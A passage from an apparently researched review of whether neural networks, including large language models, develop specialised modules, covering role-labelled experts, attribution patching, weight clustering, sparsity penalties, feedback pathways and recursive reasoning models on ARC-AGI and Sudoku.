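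The correlation of 0.71 is also weaker evidence of localisation than it seems. $C$ adds up the use of large experts across all three layers, so two networks could have the same $C$ for a task even if one used the large expert in the first layer and the other used the one in the third. The routing penalty made the networks divide tasks by difficulty, which it could do because the experts differed in size. Neither the penalty nor the unequal sizes would separate two equally hard tasks, such as recognising a voice and recognising a face.

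### Roles assigned by labelled examples

The most direct solution is to assign each expert a role. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) divided the layers of pretrained language models into four experts modelled on networks in the human brain, one each for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge.

Training has three stages. In the first, the model learns from 3,055 worked answers: 1,027 on mathematics, logic and physics; 1,028 on social situations; and 1,000 on general knowledge and reasoning about space, time and causes. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each phrase in these answers with one of the four roles, and each token goes to the expert for that role. In a story problem, a phrase about what someone believes could go to the social expert and the next calculation to the logic expert. The second stage uses the same small dataset. The third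 trains the whole model on a much larger general dataset, with nothing to keep the experts in their roles.

Even so, when AlKhamissi and colleagues checked a model with about a billion weights at several points in the third stage, questions designed for a given expert kept going to that expert. The roles survived a good deal of further training, which matters to anyone who wants to monitor a module. The test is limited, though, because nothing in that stage favoured moving a function to another expert.

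Ablation also supports these roles. Disabling the logic expert sharply reduced performance on mathematics, while disabling the social expert, the least relevant one, improved it. Disabling the language expert harmed most tasks, which is expected if the other three depend on it to process the text. Early layers mostly used the language expert and later layers used the other three more, an order that the labels did not specify.

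Comparisons with a baseline and a dense model help to identify what produced this result. For the baseline without brain-like specialisation, AlKhamissi and colleagues trained models with the same four-part structure on the same total amount of data, but left out the stage that assigns roles. These models usually performed slightly worse. In a version built on Meta's Llama 3.2 with three billion weights, for instance, the model with assigned roles solved 57.2% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 51.6% for the baseline and 58.0% for the dense model.

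The other comparison kept the labels but changed the architecture. In the successful models, each expert is a copy of an entire layer, including its attention component. In a standard mixture of experts, all the experts in a layer share one attention component and differ only in the block of ordinary units. With the standard design, the one-billion-weight Llama model developed the intended roles, but the three-billion-weight one did not. Two much smaller models specialised only partly and often relied on the language expert. The labels therefore determined how the experts divided the work, but they reliably produced that division in larger models only when each expert had its own attention component.

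Labelled examples also let the designer choose which expert takes each role, which competition alone does not allow. But the designer has to name the roles in advance, and a function that nobody thought to label could end up in any of the four experts. AlKhamissi and colleagues have not tested the method on models with more than three billion weights. They also started from pretrained models, so some of the separation may already have been there. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports largely distinct neurons for language and for several kinds of reasoning in models that had not been given such roles.

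## Do ordinary networks already contain specialised modules?

The designs so far all add something to ordinary training, such as a narrow link, a wiring cost, a router or labelled roles. If networks specialise without these additions, brain-like wiring isn't needed for specialisation, though it might still be needed for localisation. Whether researchers find modules in ordinary networks depends partly on whether they look in single units, weights or directions of activity.

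### Same tasks, different units

In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 20 cognitive tasks and found subsets of units that were active mainly during particular tasks. To compare two tasks, A and B, they calculated a score for each unit:

$$\text{FTV} = \frac{V_A - V_B}{V_A + V_B}$$

$V_A$ is the variance of the unit's activity across trials of task A, and $V_B$ is the same for task B. The score is 1 if the unit varies only during A, −1 if it varies only during B and 0 if it varies equally during both. For example, if $V_A$ is 0.09 and $V_B$ is 0.01, the score is 0.8.

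Saha and colleagues repeated the experiment with 11 tasks and two versions of a 256-unit network. The versions differed in the function each unit applies to its summed input. Softplus turns very negative sums into almost zero and leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged, while tanh maps every sum to a value between −1 and 1. Both versions got more than 95% of trials right on every task.

The researchers then compared two unrelated tasks. In one, the network responded in the direction opposite a stimulus, and in the other it reported the stronger of two stimuli. In the softplus network, 74% of units varied at least three times as much during one task as during the other, compared with 30% in the tanh network.

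The contrast between the softplus and tanh networks was sharper under ablation. The index of double dissociation is the smaller intended drop in accuracy minus the larger unintended drop, with negative values set to zero. In the invented network that judged colour and shape, the intended drops were 44 and 45 percentage points and both unintended drops were 1 point, so the index would be 0.43. For sets of units, the index was 0.59 in the softplus network and 0.00 in the tanh network.

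The two networks had the same tasks, size and possible connections, so neither the tasks nor the wiring can explain this difference. It came from the units' activation function, which both the wiring view and the task view leave out.

### Faces and objects

Vision networks are a simpler case. Besides the network that learned faces and objects together, Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained two networks with the same architecture, one on faces and one on objects. According to *A tale of two lexica*, the network trained on each task did better at it than the other network.

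This suggests that the two tasks need different features, although any network is likely to do worse on a task it wasn't trained on. The network trained on both tasks provides better evidence. Han and colleagues report that it separated into two subnetworks without a bottleneck or a wiring cost.

### Clusters in the weights

Both of these experiments started from the tasks, but another approach starts from the structure of a network's connections. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that trained networks usually divide more cleanly into densely connected clusters than untrained networks with random weights do.

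Training might produce this result just by making a few weights very large, so the researchers also compared trained networks with random ones that had the same distribution of weights. The trained networks were often, but not always, more clustered than these too. The researchers could increase the clustering by adding a training penalty or starting with clustered weights, and simple layered networks lost little accuracy.

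Clusters in a network's wiring don't necessarily do different jobs, so *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) proposes two measures of what a cluster does. Importance is how much the network's performance depends on the cluster, and coherence is how consistently its units respond to the same features of the input. A cluster that only relays the picture to later layers would be important but not coherent, whereas an unused copy of the colour signal would be coherent even though the network's performance doesn't depend on it. The results suggest that dividing a network by its wiring can reveal specialised groups of units, which people can then examine more closely.

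In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber looked for modules by learning weight masks, each of which picks out a set of connections that is enough to perform one function. For example, a network that adds two separate pairs of numbers could use the same weights for both sums, in which case the two masks would overlap almost completely. If it learned addition twice instead, the masks would hardly overlap. They found that common networks reuse functions poorly.

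A network can have separate sets of weights without having the modules a designer wants. If it learned addition twice, once for each pair of numbers, it would look specialised, because each set of weights would serve only one pair. But anyone correcting a mistake in how it adds would have to find and change both sets.

### How attribution patching works

Large language models have millions of units, too many to test one at a time. Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every unit at once.

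The method starts with pairs of prompts that are nearly the same but have different right answers. After "The keys on the table", the next word should be "are", and after "The key on the table", it should be "is". The researchers run the model on both prompts and record every unit's activity. They then calculate how sensitive the model's choice between "are" and "is" would be to a small change in each unit. A unit's attribution is

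$$a_i = \left(z_i^{\text{orig}} - z_i^{\text{alt}}\right)\frac{\partial D}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $z_i^{\text{alt}}$ are its activity on the original and alternative prompts, and $D$ is the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the alternative.

Suppose a unit's activity is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and raising it by a small amount raises $D$ by 0.4 times that amount. Its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6, so giving the unit its "key" activity while the model reads "keys" should lower $D$ by about 0.6. A unit has zero attribution if it doesn't affect the answer, even if it detects the plural perfectly, or if its activity is the same for both prompts.

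The estimate is linear, so it can be wrong if a unit's effect changes between 2.0 and 0.5. Han and colleagues therefore used attribution to choose units, then tested them by ablation.

### Four domains in six language models

Han and colleagues gave the models 46 tasks in four domains, each of which corresponds to a different network in the human brain:

- Eight language tasks tested grammar, word forms and word categories.
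- Twenty formal tasks covered arithmetic, logic, computer code and simple number sequences.
- Nine physical tasks asked, for instance, whether an object would float or sink.
- Nine social tasks asked about emotions, beliefs, goals, relationships and norms.

The six models came from four families and had between 24 and 123 billion weights. The researchers used a task for a given model only if the model answered both prompts correctly in at least 60% of pairs. Guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs. They kept only the pairs the model got fully right for the search.

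For each task, they summed each unit's attribution over all the pairs and selected the top 0.1% of units, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 units depending on the model. To compare two tasks, they divided the number of units in both sets by the number in at least one of them. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For two sets of 2,000 units, that is about 460 and 120 shared units, respectively.

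If the sets were random, two tasks would share only about two units. So the sets for tasks in different domains overlap much less than those for tasks in the same domain, but still far more than random sets would.

An algorithm given only the overlaps, without the domain names, sorted the tasks into nearly the same four groups. The agreement was 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

In the ablation experiments, the researchers used one task to select units, then measured how much ablating those units harmed performance on another task. For example, they might select the units ranked highest for adding two numbers, then ask the model for the output of a program that repeats a loop five times. While the model reads the program, the researchers replace those units' activity with the activity they would have if the loop ran only twice. If the model uses the units to read code as well as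 to add, its answer should move towards the output for two repetitions.

Across all 2,070 combinations of tasks, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The results differed considerably between domains:

| Domain | Its units replaced: drop on its other tasks | Its units replaced: drop on other domains | Other domains' units replaced: drop on its tasks |
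|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The separation is clearest for language. The social result shows the same trend but wasn't statistically significant in either direction, so the ablations don't establish that social reasoning has a separate set of units.

The 20 formal tasks also dominate the overall averages, because they make up 190 of the 290 possible pairs within a domain. Many are closely related, such as adding two numbers and adding three. If all four domains counted equally, the average drop within a domain would be about 19 points instead of 25.9. The lower figure is still about eight times the average drop on other domains.

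In another example, the researchers asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top language units to zero, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right, whereas setting the top physical units to zero led it to write grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. This is only one question, and the researchers disabled the top 5% of units for it instead of the top 0.1%.

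### Why the top 0.1% matters

A stricter or looser cut-off changes how modular the models appear. The overlaps in this table are averages over the six models, while the ablations come from one of them, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Units selected per task | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Drop, same domain | Drop, different domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
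| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Larger sets drawn from the same units overlap more by chance, so some convergence is inevitable. But two random sets of 5% of the units would overlap by about 2.6%, well below 10.2%. Most of the convergence must therefore come from units that several domains use.

Han and colleagues conclude that the most influential units are the most specialised. That seems right, but it means "largely distinct" describes the top-ranked units better than the whole computation. At the 5% cut-off, replacing one domain's units substantially impairs performance on the others. The models seem to have a specialised core for each domain and many less influential units with mixed roles.

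The size of the drops also depends on how the researchers disabled the units. Giving the units their activity from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. When the researchers instead gave the units in Qwen2.5-32B their average activity, the drop within a domain shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0 for formal tasks, from 19.6 to 6.2 for language and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. Drops across domains were still smaller than drops within a domain.

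Giving the chosen units misleading activity shows how strongly they can steer an answer, while giving them average activity shows how much the model depends on them. The drop of 1.8 points suggests that the model can do most of its physical reasoning without the top 0.1%, either because other units hold the same information or because the work is spread over many more units. A small set of influential units may therefore be enough to steer a model, but probably not to remove an ability.

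### Distinct units in the same layers

All four domains have most of their top units in the same middle and late layers, and only language also has a substantial number in early layers. Within each layer, the domains have largely different top units.

Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, each with 27,648 of these units. The top 0.1% for a task comes to about 1,770 units, an average of about 28 per layer. The order of units within a layer has no meaning, so the top units don't form a distinct region. To monitor physical reasoning, a researcher would need a list of scattered units, and a new list for every model.

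This specialisation doesn't give each domain a separate location, and narrow links between groups of layers wouldn't either. Everything leaving the middle layers would pass through the same link, whatever its domain. To give each domain its own location, a designer would have to split the layers into parallel pathways, as Jarvis and colleagues did for digits and whole numbers.

The six models were similar in which tasks shared units, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 between pairs of models. But this correlation only compares relationships between tasks. Arithmetic could share more units with computer code than with emotions in every model, even if those units were in different positions each time.

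The method also leaves out part of the computation. Han and colleagues measured attribution only at the last token before the answer, and only in the blocks of ordinary units, not in the attention components. A model might compute several words earlier that an object is made of iron, then use attention to copy that fact to the end of the prompt. The analysis would miss the units that did this earlier computation, and they might be more mixed or more specialised than the ones it found.

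### Could the prompts explain the result?

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words. Physical questions mention objects and materials, and social ones mention people and feelings. A model might therefore use the same units for tasks in one domain because they share vocabulary rather than because they require similar reasoning.

Han and colleagues compared the groups they had found with groups based only on the meaning or wording of the prompts. Their groups, based on the overlap of units, had an agreement of 0.78 with the four domains. The best of the alternatives used a separate model to represent the meaning of whole sentences and reached 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted higher overlap after they controlled for similarity between prompts. The coefficient was lowest, at 0.14, when they controlled for sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three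 measures of similarity. Similar meanings probably account for some of the pattern, but not all of it.

The researchers also ran the search on GPT-2, a much smaller model with 124 million weights. It got both prompts right in 77% of language pairs but in only 3% to 9% of pairs in the other domains. Those low scores are worse than guessing because GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times as high as overlap between them, compared with an average of 4.4 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6, and the remaining effect was barely detectable.

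This is good evidence that the prompts alone don't produce the four groups. Han and colleagues make the stronger claim that modular organisation depends on being able to solve the tasks. But if a model gives the same answer to both prompts, it isn't using the difference between them, so attribution patching will detect little. GPT-2 also differs from the large models in size, age and training. Measuring one model repeatedly during training would show much better whether its units separate as its reasoning improves.

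Han and colleagues argue that units specialise because mixed units cause interference. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require logic, an understanding of motives and some knowledge of how bullets travel all at once, and the signals for these could interfere with each other if they shared units. Mixing could also disrupt learning, because a change that improves arithmetic might damage social reasoning. Nothing in the models' training penalises active units, so saving energy, a common explanation for specialisation in brains, can't be the reason here.

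The results support the task view in language models, but they don't isolate the cause, because the researchers didn't vary the tasks, the wiring or the function inside each unit. The comparison with the human brain also needs some caution. Researchers have never tested many of the 46 tasks in a brain scanner, so assigning a task to a brain network is often an informed guess.

### Why earlier searches gave mixed results

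Badr AlKhamissi, Greta Tuckute and others had already searched language models for specialised units in 2025, using the method that locates language areas in a person's brain. They selected the units whose activity differed most between two conditions. Han and colleagues report that this approach found units with a causal role in language, but gave mixed results for reasoning.

One possible reason is that the method selects units by activity alone. While a model solves an arithmetic problem, a unit might respond to digits, or to the prompt's length or difficulty, without affecting the answer. Attribution patching compares each unit's activity on two versions of the same problem, so anything the versions share cancels out. It then multiplies the difference by the unit's effect on the answer, which removes units that have no effect. Han and colleagues didn't run both methods on the same models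 and tasks, so this explanation is untested.

For language, both methods found units that the models use. The choice of method seems to matter for reasoning, which safety researchers would most like to locate.

### Modules as directions of activity

In all of these searches, a module is assumed to be a set of units or weights. Saha and colleagues also looked for modules in directions of activity, which is how they found a dissociation in the tanh network, with an index of 0.47. In the softplus network, searching directions raised the index only from 0.59 to about 0.7, because its units already separated the two tasks.

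They found a more extreme case in networks that report either the motion or the colour of moving, coloured dots. Removing sets of units, or combinations of units at right angles to one another, did not clearly separate the two tasks, but removing more general combinations did. Removing a set of 15 combinations for motion lowered accuracy on motion by about 39 percentage points and accuracy on colour by less than 4, while removing the combinations for colour mainly lowered accuracy on colour.

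The single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion explained 77% of its variation, but removing that direction from the network's activity changed accuracy by less than half a point. The network didn't depend on the direction, even though activity along it contained information about the motion's strength.

With enough freedom to combine units, an algorithm could find "modules" in anything. Saha and colleagues tested for this by comparing the combinations they had learned with random ones that stretched the activity just as much. The index was 0.26 for the learned combinations and about 0.001 for the random ones. When they shuffled the right answers and learned new combinations, the index was 0.01.

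The method also gives a near-zero index for two similar tasks, as it should. One of the 11 tasks is to report the stronger of two stimuli, and another is the same comparison with a delay between the stimuli. Even in the most favourable setting, the index for this pair was 0.05 in the softplus network and 0.00 in the tanh network. If a network uses the same machinery for both tasks, it can't lose one and keep the other, whichever combinations the researchers try.

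Researchers looked for separate directions in pretrained vision models for a picture's content and its artistic style. They tested a model on 100 scenes, each in 100 styles, and found the 99 pictures most similar to each one. In the Swin-Base model, these neighbours shared the picture's style about 16 times as often when similarity was measured along the style directions as along the content directions. When the researchers used sets of units instead of directions, the ratio was only 1.1. Small language models showed a similar gain from using directions to separate grammar and meaning.

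These vision and language tests measure which pictures or sentences are similar along a set of directions. They don't show that the models rely on those directions, and the failure of the single motion direction is a reason not to assume so.

The recurrent networks show that functions can be separable even when single units have mixed selectivity. But finding the directions that separate two functions requires examples of both, and the directions would be different in another training run.

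### Does sparsity make the parts clearer?

If ordinary training leaves functions partly mixed, a penalty on wiring might separate them more cleanly. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, from October 2026, tests this in networks with three layers of 300 units. Each network receives two binary numbers, $a$ and $b$, and learns to calculate $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ at the same time.

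After training, the researchers set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much each of the five answers changed. For each calculation, they selected the weights with the largest effects, up to a quarter of the weights in each layer. They then kept only those weights and tested the network on all five calculations. This shows whether the selected weights are enough for a calculation, whereas ablation, which removes them, shows whether the network needs them.

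Without a penalty, the selected sets were large and didn't fully preserve their own calculations. With a strong L1 penalty, the sets were much smaller and preserved accuracy almost completely. A penalty on squared weights was much less effective.

The researchers also scored how strongly the selected weights' influence was concentrated on single calculations. In the deepest of the three layers, the typical score was 0.28 without a penalty, 0.48 with a weak one and 0.88 with a stronger one. The first layer remained comparatively mixed, so computation became more specialised in later layers. The order is broadly the same in Han and colleagues' language models, where the reasoning domains separate in the middle and late layers.

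A score of 0.88 makes the separation look more complete than it is. The researchers measured accuracy bit by bit, so random guesses would get about half the bits right, and the calculations also have much in common. In further experiments, they made the network prioritise one calculation. Even in the two versions with the best separation, a selected set preserved its own calculation only 16 to 19 percentage points better than the others, relative to the full network.

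The researchers used the last calculation, $a(a+b)$, to test whether the selected weights could be reused. They took the weights selected for addition and fed their output, together with $a$, into the weights selected for multiplication. If $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 5, the first part gives 8 and the second gives 24. They also tried calculating $a^2$ and $ab$ separately and adding the results, 9 + 15, which also gives 24. Both routes worked well without retraining.

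The researchers connected the parts themselves and converted each result into clean binary digits before passing it on. They showed that the parts can be reused, but not that the network had reused them when it learned $a(a+b)$. Their result is therefore compatible with the finding of Csordás and colleagues that networks reuse functions poorly, since a network can contain a working adder and still learn addition again elsewhere.

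The researchers also found a similar pattern in a very small transformer, but they had chosen the five calculations and given each its own outputs. They leave open whether the method would work when nobody has listed the tasks, as is usual with a language model.

### A connectome made from features

In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (ICML 2026), Deng and Jin searched for modules without starting from a list of tasks. They studied two versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 270 million and 1 billion weights. To get parts that people can interpret, they used transcoders, extra networks that imitate a layer using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each layer had 16,384 features. They then ran the models on a million tokens of web text and connected features that tended to be active together.

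The resulting networks had communities of closely connected features, a few very well-connected hubs and short routes between most features. Deng and Jin report that these and other properties were quantitatively similar to those of the cortex, and that many hubs and communities were interpretable.

This evidence supports modularity less directly than the ablations do. Features for "goalkeeper" and "penalty" will often be active together because both words appear in articles about football. A map of joint activity could therefore show the topics in the text, even if the model processed each feature separately. *A Path Already Walked* warns that the choice of text and the rule for drawing connections can each change the result. A stronger test would be to disable one community and check whether the model loses a particular ability.

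### What counts as a part

The most consistent finding across the experiments is that ordinary networks separate functions with little in common, such as grammar and arithmetic or faces and objects, while closely related functions use many of the same parts of the network. This favours the task view and means that some specialisation can develop without brain-like wiring.

The studies disagree about how complete the separation is, largely because they count different things as parts. The tanh network has no modules made of units, but it has clear modules made of directions. A language model looks highly modular when only the most influential 0.1% of its units are considered, and much less modular when the top 5% are. Separate weights for two functions may be specialised parts or two copies of the same part.

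Units and groups of units matter most for Helm-Burger's proposal, because wiring can separate them. Directions may still be enough for understanding or editing a single trained model.

None of these experiments tested whether functions stay in the same positions when an ordinary language model is trained again. Researchers could test this with Han and colleagues' method by finding the top 2,000 units for arithmetic in two separately trained copies and counting how many are in the same positions. The number should be close to chance, perhaps a handful.

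## What do feedback pathways add?

In one version of Helm-Burger's proposal, feedback pathways carry information from later modules back to earlier ones. The later module's activity then affects what the earlier module does next, so the network has to run its modules several times on the same input, whereas a network without feedback can process it in a single pass. The weights stay the same each time, so four passes through modules A and B amount to a chain of eight modules in which all the As are identical and so are all the Bs.

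### Driving and modulatory feedback

Feedback can affect a unit in two ways. Driving feedback adds to the unit's ordinary input, while modulatory feedback only multiplies activity that the ordinary input has already produced:

$$h_{\text{driving}} = f(u+v) \qquad h_{\text{modulatory}} = f(u)\,(1+v)$$

Here $u$ is the unit's summed input from earlier modules, $v$ is the feedback signal, and $f$ is the function that turns negative sums into zero. If $u$ is 0.4 and $v$ is 0.5, driving feedback gives an activity of 0.9 and modulatory feedback gives 0.6. If $u$ is 0, driving feedback gives 0.5, but modulatory feedback gives 0. A negative $v$ lowers activity with either kind of feedback.

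Driving feedback can put new content into an earlier module, such as a guess about what a picture shows. Modulatory feedback is more limited only in that it has no effect where the earlier module is inactive. It can still carry content. For example, if ten units are active, a later module can send ten values by raising each unit's activity by a different amount.

### Repeated passes through a narrow link

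A link of $k$ units can carry at most $k$ values per pass, or $kT$ values over $T$ passes. For example, a module of 10,000 units with a 100-unit link can send at most 100 values in one pass (1% of its number of units) and 1,600 values in 16 passes (16%).

The later passes add something only if the sending module's activity changes. Otherwise the link carries the same 100 values every time. Feedback can cause this change, even if it is purely modulatory. Suppose the sending module has two units with activities of 3 and 5, and the link is a single unit that adds them. The first pass delivers 8. If feedback then doubles the first unit's activity, the second pass delivers 11. The difference, 3, is the first unit's original activity, and subtracting it from 8 gives the second unit's activity, 5, so the two passes together convey both values over a link that can carry only one at a time.

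This weakens the argument for bottlenecks, because needing extra steps to split a calculation across a narrow link matters less if the network can take more steps. Béna and Goodman's experiments fit this reasoning, since specialisation kept falling when the modules had new information to exchange at each step.

Some networks also run for longer on harder inputs. The same link would then be able to carry more information in total, so modules that looked separate in simple tests might share much more work on hard problems.

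### How feedback could narrow a module's job

Feedback could also make modules more specialised. Suppose an early module stores 1,000 facts about a scene, and a later module receives a question that depends on one of them. Without feedback, the early module has no information about which fact matters, so it has to send all 1,000. With feedback, the later module can specify the fact using ten on-off values, which have 1,024 combinations, and the early module can send back only that fact. The early module then only stores and retrieves facts, while the later one only works out which fact to use. Recurrent independent mechanisms use a similar kind of selection when their modules read from one another.

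Both arguments are about what a network could do with feedback, but the arrangement that training produces probably depends on the task. Looking up a fact takes one short exchange between modules, whereas a calculation whose every step depends on many values from both modules would use all the extra capacity.

### Feedback between vision and hearing

*Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences* tests feedback in a network with a compute graph based on the human brain. Four of its modules represent visual areas and three auditory areas. The researchers used diffusion scans of 50 adults to determine which areas to connect. They inferred each connection's direction from the cortex's layers, because areas with thicker, more distinct upper layers tend to send signals forward. In the resulting graph, all the visual areas send driving signals to the auditory areas,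 which send feedback to the visual ones.

The comparison networks had the same connections but different directions. One reversed the connections between vision and hearing, three had the direction of each connection set by a coin toss, and another used only driving connections. All had about 280,000 weights, and each design was trained from ten random starts.

The networks had to name a digit from a picture or a recording while also receiving the other signal. Sometimes the target was ambiguous and the other signal gave the right answer, and sometimes the target was clear and the other signal was misleading. The input didn't indicate which case applied. In the most demanding version, the networks learned the visual and auditory tasks together, and an extra input indicated whether to name the picture or the sound. The feedback in this version was mostly modulatory, with a weaker driving part.

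| Measure | Brain-based | Reversed | Random 1 | Random 2 | Random 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: clear picture, misleading sound | 86% | 29% | 87% | 40% | 43% |
| Accuracy: clear sound, misleading picture | 90% | 93% | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| Answers that matched the picture when both were ambiguous | 62% | 23% | 57% | 27% | 29% |

The direction of the connections changed the networks' behaviour. The brain-based network relied more on vision, as people tend to, but one random graph did about as well, so this result did not require copying the brain. The researchers point out that their sound recordings were less varied than their pictures and easier to learn from, which led some networks to rely too heavily on sound. A bias towards vision protected against this, but it might be a disadvantage with other data.

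The researchers also measured how specialised each module was. For each stimulus, they found the four others that produced the most similar activity in the module and counted how many shared its label. A high score means the module sorts stimuli by digit. In the visual tasks, the auditory modules of the brain-based and reversed networks mostly sorted stimuli this way only when the sounds were useful. In the network with only driving connections, the later auditory modules did so even when the sounds were irrelevant.

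The second visual area and the middle auditory area differed only in their connections, and in one random graph the second visual area became an auditory module. In the auditory tasks, the network with only driving connections developed very different specialisations from one training run to the next, while the brain-based and reversed networks were more predictable. This is some evidence that fixed feedback makes it more predictable where functions develop.

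However, the researchers did not ablate the modules, so the scores don't show which ones the networks needed for each task. Pictures always entered through one module and sounds through another, which would make some roles predictable even without feedback. The networks were also densely connected, so the study doesn't test feedback through a bottleneck.

### A slow module and a fast one

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, proposed a network whose two modules work at different speeds, loosely modelled on the brain. The slow module is meant to plan and the fast one to work out details. In simplified form, their updates are

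$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L + z_H + x) \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H + z_L)$$

where $x$ is the puzzle, $z_L$ and $z_H$ are the states of the fast and slow modules, and $f_L$ and $f_H$ are two small transformers. The fast state changes twice, then the slow state changes once, and the network repeats this cycle. An output layer turns the slow state into an answer. The model can then start another round from its current states, for up to 16 rounds.

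The feedback here is driving, because the whole slow state is added to the fast module's input. Both states have 512 numbers for each position in the puzzle, so the link is as wide as the modules. The design limits how often the slow module receives information, but not how much it receives each time.

Wang and colleagues tested the model on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In June 2025 they reported that their model, with only 27 million weights, scored 40.3% on the first version, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that the model scored 32% on hidden puzzles from the first version and 2% on the harder second version. It considered the 32% score impressive for such a small model, but did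 not regard the 2% score as meaningful progress.

Wang and colleagues also claim that the modules learned to represent information differently. They used the measure of independent directions that Deb and colleagues applied to topographic networks. While the trained model solved 100 Sudoku puzzles, the slow state scored about 90 and the fast state about 30. In an untrained copy, the scores were 41 and 42, so the difference came from training. They compare this difference to one in the mouse cortex, where activity in higher areas varies in more directions.

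They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. We also can't tell what a module does from the number of directions in which its state varies. The output layer reads the answer from the slow state, so that state has to differ between puzzles with different solutions. That alone might explain why it varies in so many directions.

### How much the two modules contribute

ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left the rest of the training procedure unchanged. The transformer came within about five percentage points of the original model, and the two did equally well with only one round. The original model used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

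The number of rounds mattered much more. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using more rounds during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but tested with one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one. The rounds are a form of feedback too, since the model's state returns to its own input, but they don't require separate modules.

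Experiments on Sudoku suggest the same conclusion. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module and doubled the number of layers in the fast one. This version did about as well or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that a recurrent transformer with a single state solved slightly more puzzles than the two-module model, with broadly the same training and number of weights.

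The modules might still do different jobs even if the division doesn't improve performance, so Rodrigues and Kang also intervened on each state. In the model trained on Sudoku, setting the slow state to zero in the last round lowered the share of correct cells by 26 percentage points. Doing the same to the fast state in a single round had a much smaller effect. Freezing the slow state after the start lowered the share by 9.1 points, while freezing the fast state made almost no difference. The model therefore seems to store its developing solution mainly in the slow state.

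A separate copy trained to find paths through mazes worked differently. Rodrigues and Kang replaced one state with the corresponding state from another maze. From the fifth round onwards, replacing the fast state reduced the rate of valid paths by 43 to 56 points. Replacing the slow state had little effect until the last round, when it reduced the rate by 26 points. In this model, the fast state seems to carry the developing path, and the slow state seems to matter most for the final output.

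The same architecture therefore divided computation between its states differently after training on different tasks. Someone who monitored the slow state because of the Sudoku results would have missed most of the maze calculation. The experiments show that the states have different roles within one task, but they don't show a double dissociation between tasks.

It was also easier to read information from the model's states than to find out whether the model used it. Simple readouts could detect violations of Sudoku rules from either state with about 88% accuracy. But when Rodrigues and Kang removed the directions these readouts relied on, the model's performance changed no more than when they removed random directions.

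### One small network instead of two

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the biological explanation with a simpler one, in which one of the two states holds the current answer and the other holds intermediate reasoning. Her Tiny Recursive Model uses a single two-layer network to update both. It revises the reasoning six times, then the answer once, and runs this cycle three times in each round.

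The Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million weights, scored 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on the second. Its paper won first place in the competition's 2025 paper awards, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) notes that the model chose each answer by majority vote after solving many altered copies of the puzzle, and that the original paper didn't fully separate the effect of voting from the network's own ability.

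Tests on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles help to separate the effects of having two states and two networks. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports the first three results below, and Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, quote the other two from her work:

| Design | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 55.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model: one network, two states | 87.4% |
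| Same, with a separate network for each state | 82.4% |
| Same, with one state | 71.9% |
| Same, with more than two states | 77.6% |

Keeping the answer separate from the reasoning helped, but giving each its own network made the results worse, even though it doubled the number of weights. This suggests that the benefit came from having two places to store information rather than two specialised processors. Most of the improvement over the older model seems to have come from the training method. The Tiny Recursive Model solved just 56.5% when it used a shortcut like the older model's, which calculates corrections from only the last updates.

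Glass and colleagues then varied the feedback while keeping the data, the number of weights and the amount of computation the same. They merged the two states into one whose values change at different speeds. The fastest values copy the network's latest output, while the slowest move 1/49 of the way towards it at each update. If the output stayed constant for a round of 21 updates, the slowest values would move about 35% of the way towards it. The output layer reads only the slower half of these values.

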